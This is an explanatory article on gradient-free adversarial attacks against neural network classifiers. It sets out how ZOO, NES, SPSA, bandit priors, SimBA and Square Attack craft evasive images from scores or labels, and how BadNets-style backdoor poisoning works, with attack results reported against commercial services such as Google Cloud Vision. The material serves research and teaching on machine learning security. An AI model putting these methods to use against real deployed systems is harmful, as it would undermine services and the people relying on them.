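# Gradient-free optimisation in adversarial and poisoning attacks on neural networks

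## What is a gradient-free attack, and why would an attacker use one?

A gradient-free attack on a neural network is a search for a harmful input, or for harmful training data, that uses only the model's outputs, which may be scores, loss values or labels. The attacker never sees the model's gradients. These attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make learning systems fail. They matter largely because people who want to fool a commercial system seldom have a copy of it from which to compute gradients.

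An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model errs on it, without changing the model itself. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that a model trained on it is faulty. Evasion is simpler and has the longer record with neural networks. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases of evasion to spam filters in 2004. It dates the turn to neural networks to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find misleading inputs. Gradient-free attacks were developed later, for cases where the attacker does not have the gradients.

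### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one and that people read as probabilities. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the label is the class with the largest value, "cat".

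A loss function measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. For the cat photograph it is 0.41; if the probability of "cat" fell to 0.10, it would be 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. An evasion attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large, which Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, sets out as a constrained optimisation problem. With δ for the change to the input, it reads:

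maximise L(h(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Without it the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture of the cat with one of a dog.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 3,072 entries. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute them all with one forward and one backward pass. Without the weights, an attacker must submit altered images and infer from the outputs which alterations help. Designers of gradient-free attacks mostly try to reduce the number of queries this takes.

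The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, such as "fox", and minimises the loss measured against that label instead. Targeted attacks are harder, and much harder with a thousand classes, because only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as success. Success rates for the two kinds of attack therefore can't be compared directly.

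### Measuring the size of a change

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three distances commonly used to set a budget for changes to an image. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. For example, we can take a grey image of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and alter it in two ways.

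| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten one pixel by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Brighten all four pixels by 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A budget of one pixel in L0 allows the first change but not the second, while a budget of 0.1 in L-infinity allows only the second. The choice of norm therefore determines whether an attack can change a few pixels a lot or the whole picture slightly. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three norms is a perfect measure of what people notice. Image size also matters. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 on 3,072 values permits an L2 change of up to about 2.8, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing both the norm and the number of values.

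### The white-box yardstick

With the weights in hand, the standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a little off, since here the attacker climbs.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it in essentially this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(h(xₜ), y)) )

The attacker computes the gradient at the current image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. After enough rounds, the loss stops rising. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.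 Their evidence comes from experiments on small images, and they concede that isolated, higher peaks in the loss may exist. PGD is still the yardstick because of this finding, and a gradient-free attack that performs nearly as well loses little by not using gradients.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker knows the weights and can compute exact gradients. Access limited to submitting inputs and reading outputs is usually called "black-box", but that term covers two very different cases, seeing scores and seeing only labels. Here is what the attacker gets at each of the three levels for the cat photograph, before and after darkening one pixel a little. The second column of values is invented, but such small changes are typical.

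| Access | Original photograph | One pixel slightly darker |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, logits, loss and the derivative for every pixel | The same, and largely predictable in advance |
| Score-based | cat 0.665, dog 0.245, fox 0.090 | cat 0.664, dog 0.246, fox 0.090 |
| Label-only | cat | cat |

An attacker who sees the model's scores can tell that darkening the pixel helped slightly, but one who sees only labels learns nothing until the image reaches the boundary where the label changes from "cat" to something else.

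Real services have differed in how much of a model's output they reveal. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) noted that Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a probability, Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for only its top few classes, and Google Photos showed labels with no scores. They then attacked one ImageNet classifier under matching restrictions, using targeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. With full scores, they succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries, where a query is one input submitted to the target. With only the top class and its score, they succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. With only the top label, they succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

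Those figures are old, and later methods need far fewer queries, but the ordering is instructive. Clarifai charged at least 2.40 dollars per thousand queries beyond the first 2,500, so the median label-only attack would have cost about 6,500 dollars for a single image. The company might also have noticed the millions of near-identical uploads.

### Borrowing another model's gradients

An attacker can also work almost entirely without access to the target. They build or download a surrogate model, use its gradients to craft an adversarial image, and submit that image to the target in the hope that it fools both models. Researchers call this transfer, and it works surprisingly often, apparently because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

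Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can fool a model using only the labels it returns. They had MetaMind, an online service, train a digit classifier whose internals they could not inspect. They then drew 100 digits by hand, asked the service to label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. From each digit they made a new one, shifted in the direction to which the surrogate's output was most sensitive, and had the service label those too. After doubling the set six times in this way, they had 6,400 labelled inputs. The surrogate classified only 67% of digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the adversarial digits built on it fooled MetaMind. A second surrogate, which started from 150 digits in a standard test set, raised that to 84.24%. The conditions favoured the attacker, because each pixel could move by 0.3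 on the 0–1 scale and the attack was untargeted, meaning any wrong label counted as a success.

Building a surrogate takes a fixed amount of work, but after that, unlike with direct search, each further adversarial image needs no search on the target. Royer therefore describes the surrogate approach as efficient for producing many examples, and gradient estimation as efficient for producing a few. The two can also be combined. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tested such a combination on Google Cloud Vision and reports a 91% success rate on 100 images, with 20 surrogates and an average of 2.9 queries per image. An attack counted as successful if it changed the top label to any other, which is a lenient test because the service has thousands of labels, some of them close in meaning.

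Ilyas and colleagues point out that transfer is less dependable when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. It is also less dependable when the target has been trained to resist attacks. A model that Mądry and colleagues trained this way on small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under transfer attacks, so attackers who relied on transfer would have missed a good part of its weakness.

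### Reasons to do without gradients

Attackers most often use gradient-free attacks because the model's owner keeps the weights private. Google Cloud Vision is the standard example. In 2018, outsiders could only send it images and read the scores, and Google did not even publish a list of the possible labels.

A second reason to use a gradient-free attack is that some systems contain a step with no useful derivative, which is a problem even for an attacker with full access to the system. A decision tree, for example, compares an input value with a threshold such as 0.5. Its output stays flat as the value rises towards the threshold, then jumps. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it doesn't show the attacker how to change the input. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) nevertheless lists decision trees among the models that adversarial examples affect.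 A gradient-free attack only tries inputs and compares outputs, so it doesn't need the derivative. For the same reason, it can get past gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although the model is no more robust.

Third, the data the attacker wants to change may be discrete. A pixel can be made 1% brighter, but a word moved 1% of the way towards another word is no longer a word. Programs are even more constrained, because altered malware still has to run. NIST notes that attacks designed for continuous data produce infeasible examples in such settings. Gradient methods can sometimes be adapted, however. NIST's taxonomy also describes FENCE, a white-box framework that applies gradient optimisation to discrete network data by modelling the dependencies between features.

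It is less clear how often real attackers run such searches. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues that examined 4,600 samples a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. The experimental literature measures what a patient and skilled attacker could do, but most attackers may not go to that much effort.

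### What the word covers

Authors don't agree on what "gradient-free" means. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) applies the label to one early attack and puts methods that reconstruct a gradient from scores under a separate heading, "gradient estimation", implying that they are not gradient-free. But the survey also describes a solver named "Randomized Gradient Free" under that heading, and Mahmood and Rathbun cover a related attack, "prior-guided random gradient-free", which estimates gradients too. Royer prefers "derivative-free" as the umbrella term and uses "zeroth-order" only for methods that estimate gradients.

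The broad sense is more useful for security because it groups attacks by what the attacker needs from the target. A method that estimates a gradient from scores and a genetic algorithm that evolves images both need only the target's outputs. From here on, "gradient-free" and "zeroth-order" both mean any method that uses only function values or labels, including methods that estimate a gradient from them. This definition excludes pure transfer attacks, which compute exact gradients on a different model.

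### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

A poisoning attack happens before the model is finished. The attacker adds or alters some share of the training set, called the poisoning rate, and waits for somebody to train a model on it. The aim may be to make the model worse overall or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs.

A backdoor is a more selective kind of damage, a hidden response to a trigger in the input. In BadNets, which NIST names as the first backdoor poisoning attack, Gu and colleagues in 2017 added a small patch as the trigger to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class and then assigned any image with the patch to it. The attacker has to act twice, first altering the training data and later adding the trigger to an input.

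Relabelled images are easy to spot if anybody looks. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every altered sample with a label that seems right. Sometimes attackers have to use it because they don't control the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a shared malware database, for instance, but antivirus engines assign its label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors that change labels.

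A gradient-free attacker can in principle search for effective poisoned samples the same way as for an adversarial perturbation, by trying candidates and keeping what works, but each trial is more expensive. An evasion query cost about a quarter of a cent at Clarifai's old rate, whereas measuring exactly how well a batch of poisoned samples works requires training a model on it. This is because poisoning is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation (the training) nested inside another (the attack).

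## How can a gradient be estimated from a model's scores?

An attacker who sees a model's scores can compute the loss for any input they submit. To estimate the slope of the loss in one direction, they change an input slightly in that direction and divide the change in loss by the size of the step. With slopes from enough directions, they can build an approximate gradient and use it in a white-box attack such as PGD. The rest of the attack stays the same, so the main practical question is how many queries a usable estimate takes.

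### One pixel value at a time

Let f(x) be the loss at image x, and let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If the loss is smooth, changing pixel value i by a small amount h gives

f(x + h eᵢ) ≈ f(x) + h gᵢ + ½ h² cᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient entry the attacker wants and cᵢ is the curvature. A change of −h reverses the sign of the middle term and leaves the other two alone. Subtracting the second result from the first therefore removes both f(x) and the curvature, and dividing by 2h gives the central difference:

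gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h

The forward difference, [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x)] / h, needs about half as many queries as the central difference because it reuses f(x) for every pixel value. However, the curvature term no longer cancels, so the error shrinks in proportion to h rather than h².

The function f = x₁² + 3x₂ has gradient (2, 3) at the point (1, 2). With a step of h = 0.1, the forward difference for x₁ is (1.21 − 1) / 0.1 = 2.1, while the central difference is (1.21 − 0.81) / 0.2 = 2, which is exact. Both methods give 3 for x₂.

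This works well with two variables, but a photograph has too many. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier and a common target in attack papers, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 variables. One full gradient by central differences takes 536,406 queries, which would have cost about 1,290 dollars at Clarifai's old rate, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

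### Random directions

The attacker can instead change every pixel value at once, along a random direction u of length 1. The slope along u is the inner product of u with the gradient, and multiplying that slope by u gives the part of the gradient that lies along u. With d variables, a random direction captures on average a fraction 1/d of the gradient, so the attacker multiplies by d to compensate. Averaging over q directions gives

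ĝ = (d/q) · Σ [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)] / μ · uᵢ

where μ is the length of each probe. This takes q + 1 queries however large the image is, or 2q with central differences. Many authors draw each entry of u from a Gaussian with variance 1 instead. The squared length of u is then already about d, so the factor d drops out.

Here is the same example with central differences along two directions, each with probes of length 0.1.

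| Direction | Loss forwards | Loss backwards | Slope | Estimate (2 × slope × direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 7.3636 | 6.6436 | 3.6 | (4.32, 5.76) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 7.0264 | 6.9864 | 0.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Average | | | | (2, 3) |

The first estimate is twice as long as the true gradient, and the second has the wrong sign for x₁. Their average is exact because the two directions are at right angles and span the plane. With an image, the attacker can in practice test only a tiny fraction of the directions needed for an exact estimate.

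### Smoothing bias and variance

Random-direction estimates have a systematic error, or bias, because their probes measure the loss a little way from x. They therefore estimate the gradient of a blurred loss, F(x) = E[f(x + μu)], which is the average loss over random probes μu around x. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) show in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* that the gradient of the blurred loss differs from the true gradient by at most μL√d, where L limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place.

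That favours a tiny μ, but the limited precision of scores makes very small values unreliable. Suppose a service rounds its probabilities to three decimals and the attacker sets μ to 0.0001. Usually both queries return the same number, so the slope appears to be zero. Occasionally the rounded scores differ by 0.001, and the slope appears to be 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10. In the variance bound that Qiu and colleagues derive, the part due to noisy scores grows as 1/μ², so attackers have to tune μ for each target. The blurring also helps with decision trees. A tree's output is flat except at its thresholds, but the blurred version slopes near them, which gives the attacker a direction to follow.

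The larger problem is variance, which arises because the directions are random. In a space of many dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For q random directions in d dimensions, the cosine is about √(q/d), so doubling it takes four times as many directions. With 50 directions on an Inception-v3 image, the cosine is about 0.014. The estimate is also about 73 times longer than the gradient, because the part along the true gradient has roughly the right length and the rest is noise.

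### Why a poor estimate is enough

An estimate can be useful even when its cosine with the true gradient is only 0.014. Each term of the estimate is the slope along some direction multiplied by that direction, so its inner product with the true gradient is the square of the slope, which can't be negative. Apart from bias and rounding, then, a small enough step along the estimate never lowers the loss, though it raises the loss more slowly than a step along the true gradient would.

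Small gains also add up over many steps because each step uses new random directions, so the errors are unrelated and partly cancel while the correct parts accumulate. If the gradient stayed fixed for 200 steps, the attacker would have probed 10,000 directions, and the combined estimate would have a cosine of about 0.19 with the true gradient. The gradient does change as the image changes, but slowly. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) followed estimated-gradient attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the cosine between the true gradients at successive steps was typically about 0.9.

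The same paper tested how much of the gradient an attacker has to get right. In a single-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the researchers set a random 20% of the signs correctly and chose the rest by coin flip, so about 60% were right. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, however, an estimate from 50 random directions gets only about 50.4% of the signs right, so the result doesn't show that one such estimate is enough. Attacks that use these estimates work because they take many steps.

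### ZOO

The first attack to estimate gradients of a large network in this way was ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, started from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen label. Their version minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log Fᵢ(x) − log Fₜ(x), 0 )

Here x₀ is the original image, Fᵢ(x) is the probability the model gives to class i, t is the target class, and c balances the two terms. The second term reaches zero once the target class has the highest probability. The white-box attack uses logits in that term, which a black-box attacker can't see, but log-probabilities work equally well. Softmax divides each class's exponentiated logit by the same total, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. For the cat photograph,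 with "fox" as the target, log 0.665 − log 0.090 is 2, the same as the difference between the logits 2 and 0.

ZOO picks pixel values at random, measures the slope for each by central difference with h = 0.0001, and updates those values without first estimating the full gradient. The researchers processed 128 values at a time, so one iteration took 256 queries. They set the size of each update with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps a running average of past slopes for each variable and scales it by their typical size. They also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. Estimating the curvature requires only f(x) in addition to the two probes, but Adam was usually faster and found smaller changes.

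The researchers added three ways to save queries on large images. The most important is dimension reduction, in which the attacker optimises a small noise image, for example 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to 299 by 299 before adding it to the photograph. This cuts the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072. The second is the hierarchical attack, used in hard cases because a coarse pattern may not be enough to fool the model. The attacker increases the resolution of the noise image to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 as the search goes on. The third is importance sampling, in which the attacker divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and samples more often from the regions where the noise has already changed most, which tend to be near the main object.

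On small images, ZOO came close to matching the white-box attack. It succeeded on all 200 untargeted attempts on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an average L2 change of 1.50 against 1.48 for the white-box attack. Its targeted attacks succeeded on 98.9% of 900 attempts on MNIST and 96.8% of attempts on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The best surrogate attack succeeded on 26.7% and 11.5% of targeted attempts, respectively.

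Those results took many queries. Chen and colleagues report iterations and running times, not query totals, but their MNIST settings allowed up to 3,000 iterations for each of up to nine values of c. That is a maximum of 6.9 million queries for a 784-pixel image, although early stopping would usually have ended the search sooner.

On ImageNet, ZOO was tested in untargeted attacks on 150 images, with at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, per image. It succeeded on 88.9% of them, with an average L2 change of 1.20. The white-box attack succeeded on all 150, with an average change of 0.37. The targeted test used a single image, chosen to be hard. The attack had to make the model classify a photograph of a bagel as a "grand piano", when the model initially gave "bagel" 97% confidence and "grand piano" 0.0006%. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without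 importance sampling, it took some 2,200 more iterations, and without the hierarchical scheme, it failed. One image is weak evidence of how much each technique helps in general, but the result suggests that reducing the number of variables matters more than choosing among them well.

### Natural evolution strategies

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues that needed a median of 11,550 queries uses random directions throughout. They derived it from natural evolution strategies, or NES, a method that optimises the average of a function over a cloud of random points instead of its value at one point. For an image x and Gaussian noise δ, that average is E[f(x + σδ)], where σ sets the width of the cloud. Its gradient is

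∇ₓ E[f(x + σδ)] = E[f(x + σδ) · δ] / σ

The right-hand side contains no derivative of f. Moving x shifts the whole cloud, so the attacker can differentiate the cloud's density instead of f. The attacker chose the formula for that density and needs the model only for values of f.

Applied directly, this formula gives very noisy estimates. In the two-variable example with a probe of 0.1, a single query along (0.6, 0.8) gives (88.4, 117.8), and one in the opposite direction gives (−79.7, −106.3). Nearly all of each estimate comes from the base value f(x) = 7, which is unrelated to the slope. The average of the two is (4.32, 5.76), the same as the central difference in the table. Ilyas and colleagues therefore always draw noise in mirrored pairs, δ and −δ, which makes their estimator a set of central differences along random Gaussian directions.

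They used σ = 0.001 and 50 queries per estimate, then took a PGD step of 0.01 using only the signs of the estimated gradient. At 50 queries a step, the median attack took 231 steps. The paper's pseudocode uses 50 pairs of queries per estimate rather than 25, which would halve the number of steps. They describe their method as 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than earlier gradient estimation such as ZOO. The bagel example fits that claim, but they ran no direct comparison, because ZOO minimises an L2 distance and their attack stays within a fixed L-infinity budget.

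The attack has to change when the service returns scores for only its top few classes, because a photograph of skiers may then have no "dog" score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore began with a photograph of a dog. They alternated between making it as similar to the skiers photograph as they could while "dog" stayed on the list, and using NES to raise the "dog" score again. On Google Cloud Vision, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, this produced a picture that looked like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

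"Natural" in the name refers to the natural gradient, which is the gradient rescaled by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to changes in its parameters. For a Gaussian cloud of fixed width, the matrix is a multiple of the identity, so rescaling changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and has no effect on an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. A natural-gradient attack can instead use the Fisher matrix of the model's output probabilities and take shorter steps in directions where the outputs change fastest. Each query returns the probabilities of all classes, so the attacker can estimate this matrix from the queries already made. For a large image, however, the full matrix is too big to store.

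### SPSA

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, which James Spall published in 1992, is close to NES with a different kind of noise. The attacker flips a coin for every pixel value to get a vector Δ of +1s and −1s, then makes two queries:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + cΔ) − f(x − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

The numerator is the same for every i, so two queries are enough to estimate all the entries. In the two-variable example, Δ = (1, 1) gives the estimate (5, 5) and Δ = (1, −1) gives (−1, 1). The other two sign patterns give the same two estimates, so the average is the correct gradient, (2, 3), but half of the draws give the wrong sign for x₁.

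Dividing by +1 or −1 is the same as multiplying by it, so SPSA is another random-direction estimator, and the cosine between its estimate and the gradient also grows as √(q/d). Each SPSA probe changes every pixel value by exactly c, whereas a Gaussian probe changes some values several times more than others. In Spall's version, both c and the step size shrink during the search, which helps the estimates converge. Attackers with a fixed query budget often keep both constant and average several draws per step. Researchers also use SPSA to check whether a defence merely masks its gradients.

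### What the attacker already knows about the gradient

*Prior Convictions* finds that combining the same slopes differently would improve the estimate little. Each slope gives one linear equation about the gradient, so k slopes give k equations in d unknowns, far too few to determine it. The standard remedy is least squares, which picks the shortest vector that satisfies all the equations. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, when k is much smaller than d, NES gives nearly the same answer as least squares, and that least squares is the best possible estimator under standard assumptions if nothing is known about the gradient in advance. Compressive sensing can recover a long vector from few measurements, but only if most entries are near zero in some representation, and the paper found no such structure in these gradients.

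But attackers know something about the gradient in advance, and this knowledge is called a prior. The cosine similarity of 0.9 between successive gradients makes the last estimate a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker can treat a square tile of pixels as a single variable.

With tiles 10 pixels wide, an Inception-v3 image has about 2,700 variables, and 50 random directions give a cosine of about 0.14 with the tiled gradient, ten times the figure without tiles. The cosine with the true gradient is this value multiplied by the cosine between the tiled and true gradients, so tiling helps as long as that second cosine is above about 0.1. ZOO's small noise image relies on the same property of photographs.

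The researchers combined both priors in a bandit algorithm, a method for making repeated choices when you learn only the payoff of the option you chose. The attacker keeps a running guess at the gradient. At each step they shift the guess slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, query the model with both versions, and move the guess towards whichever raised the loss more. They then change the image along the updated guess. Each step needs only two queries because the guess retains information from earlier ones.

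They compared this with NES in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The query figures below are averages over only the images on which NES succeeded.

| Attack | Failures, L-infinity | Queries, L-infinity | Failures, L2 | Queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, previous gradient only | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
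| Bandit, previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Restricting the averages to the same images matters because the bandit without tiles also succeeded on harder images that NES failed on. Over all its own successes, it averaged 1,781 queries, slightly more than NES. Under the L2 budget, reusing the previous gradient made only a modest difference, and most of the improvement came with the tiles. This limits the method outside image recognition, because tiling depends on neighbouring variables behaving alike, and the columns of a spreadsheet, for example, generally don't.

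A surrogate model can supply another prior. The attacker computes the surrogate's exact gradient and includes that direction among the probes, as in the prior-guided random gradient-free attack that Mahmood and Rathbun cover. A cosine of 0.05 between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is too low for a reliable transfer attack, but matching it would take about 670 random directions. Two queries along the surrogate's gradient also show whether it points uphill or downhill on the target, so even a gradient that points the wrong way is informative. If the two models have little in common, the cosine is close to zero and the attacker learns no more from this probe than from a random one. The surrogate can also be much simpler than a second classifier. Qiu and colleagues mention methods that fit a model to the loss values from past queries and use its gradients.

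### Using only the signs

Under an L-infinity budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the attacker needs one bit per pixel value instead of an accurate number. Taking signs also discards the estimate's length, so it doesn't matter that the estimate is 73 times too long. But pixel values with almost no influence on the loss then move as far as the important ones, usually in a random direction.

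An attacker can also search directly for the signs of the gradient's entries. They start with any pattern of +1s and −1s, flip a whole block, and keep the flip if the loss rises, then repeat with smaller blocks. One query tests thousands of signs together, but the attacker learns only whether flipping the whole block raises the loss. Starting with large blocks makes sense for photographs because neighbouring gradient entries tend to be similar.

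### Averaging and reusing queries

Other methods reduce noise by averaging estimates across steps. ZO-AdaMM, from 2019, does this by feeding random-direction estimates into an update like Adam's, which also scales each variable separately. A 2025 variant, R-AdaZO, computes the scaling from the averaged estimates instead of the raw ones to make it less noisy.

Qiu and colleagues propose ZoAR, a method that changes the estimate itself. They show that the usual Gaussian estimator is identical to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, applied to a task with a single step. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline from each reward to reduce variance. The f(x) in the forward difference has the same role, and without it the estimates in the NES example were about twenty times too large. Any fixed baseline leaves the average of the estimates unchanged, because random directions average to zero,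 but some baselines leave less noise than others. ZoAR uses the average of recent loss values as its baseline, which also saves the query for f(x).

ZoAR then combines the K new queries at each step with those from the previous N − 1 steps, which divides the noise term in the variance bound by N without extra queries. Because the older queries were made around earlier images, the estimate lags behind the current gradient. According to the bound, this bias grows with N and in proportion to the step size, so reuse works best when the attacker takes small steps. The bandit algorithm also exploits the similarity between successive gradients, but it stores a single running guess instead of the individual queries.

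Qiu and colleagues report that ZoAR converged 8 to 16 times faster than the plain estimator on test functions with 10,000 variables. They tested attacks on a much smaller problem, a two-layer network trained on MNIST, using two queries per step and averaging results over five runs. With ZO-AdaMM's update rule, the plain estimator took about 6,530 iterations to fool the model. The averaged baseline alone reduced that to 3,260, and adding the old queries brought it down to 1,100. The gain was smaller with R-AdaZO, from 2,330 iterations to 856, because R-AdaZO already suppresses some of the noise.

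These savings are large, but the researchers tested a model with 784 inputs and measured iterations to success, not success rates under a query limit. They also did not compare ZoAR with the bandit attack or with tiling. Old queries could be less useful on an ImageNet classifier, because the plain estimator has a far lower cosine to begin with and the image may have to move a long way before the attack succeeds.

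## How can an attack search without estimating a gradient?

An attacker can search without estimating a gradient by changing the image, checking whether the score improves, and keeping the change if it does. Every query then tests a change the attacker might keep, whereas gradient estimation uses most queries on probes that leave the image unchanged. The attacker only needs to know which of two images is better. These attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next image to try. Some propose random changes, some breed new images from earlier ones, some choose among a finite set of options, and some fit a model to the results so far.

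### Random steps in fixed directions

The simplest of these attacks is SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) implemented in fewer than 20 lines of code in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker fixes a step size and a set of perpendicular directions, each of length 1. They pick a direction at random, add a step along it to the image, and query the model with the result. If the probability of the correct class falls, they keep the step. Otherwise they try subtracting it, and if that doesn't help either, they leave the image unchanged. They never use the same direction twice, and they stop when the predicted label changes. The attack takes an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

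Because the directions are at right angles to each other, no step cancels an earlier one, and T accepted steps of size s produce an L2 change of at most s√T. Guo and colleagues used a step size of 0.2, so 400 accepted steps produce an L2 change of at most 4. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same L2 limit.

The directions can be single pixel values or the cosine waves of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The low-frequency waves are smooth patterns that spread across the whole image. When Guo and colleagues tested random directions on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency waves, compared with 73% of the single pixel values.

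In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, SimBA needed a median of 944 queries when it changed individual pixels and 582 when it changed low frequencies. In targeted attacks, the medians were 7,038 and 4,854, but the low-frequency version succeeded on only 96.5% of images, compared with 100% for the pixel version. Attacking some images apparently requires fine detail that low frequencies can't supply. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, low frequencies gave no advantage.

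The researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision, trying to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. They succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries per image, which cost $7.50 at the time.

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tried to improve the set of directions by computing them from a surrogate model's gradients. These directions easily beat single pixels but did no better overall than a well-tuned set of low frequencies, which suggests that one fixed set of directions can't do much better. SimBA is still used as a baseline, for example in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

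Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that SimBA's weakness is that each step is small and the attacker can't undo a bad one. They gave every attack an L2 budget of 5 and at most 10,000 queries per image. On ResNet-50, low-frequency SimBA failed on 12.7% of images and the bandit attack on 6.8%, although SimBA's successes took fewer queries, 582 on average against 939. Guo and colleagues had tested the same type of network with the bandit attack's default settings and reported a 19.5% failure rate and 5,251 queries. Such a large gap between two tests of the same attack suggests that the settings can matter as much as the algorithm.

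### Square Attack

Square Attack also proposes random changes and keeps those that help, but its changes are large and the attacker can reverse them. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value in a stripe raised or lowered by ε at random. The attacker then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the side length of a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at random.
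2. For each of the three colours, flip a coin and set the whole square to the original image plus ε or minus ε.
3. Query the result, and keep the new square only if the loss falls.

The loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the attack succeeds once the loss drops below zero. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, which lets the attacker correct mistakes.

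The first squares cover 5% of the image. With 10,000 queries available, the attacker halves that share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. On an image sized for Inception-v3, the square is 67 pixels wide at first, 24 after 200 steps and 4 at the end. The attacker uses large squares to find a rough pattern quickly, then smaller ones to refine it when big changes would do more harm than good.

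The attack keeps every pixel value at the edge of the budget throughout the search, except where that would push the value past black or white. If the loss is roughly linear within the budget, its best value for the attack is at a corner, where each pixel value has moved by the full ε. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful L-infinity perturbations usually look like this, so trying intermediate values would mostly waste queries.

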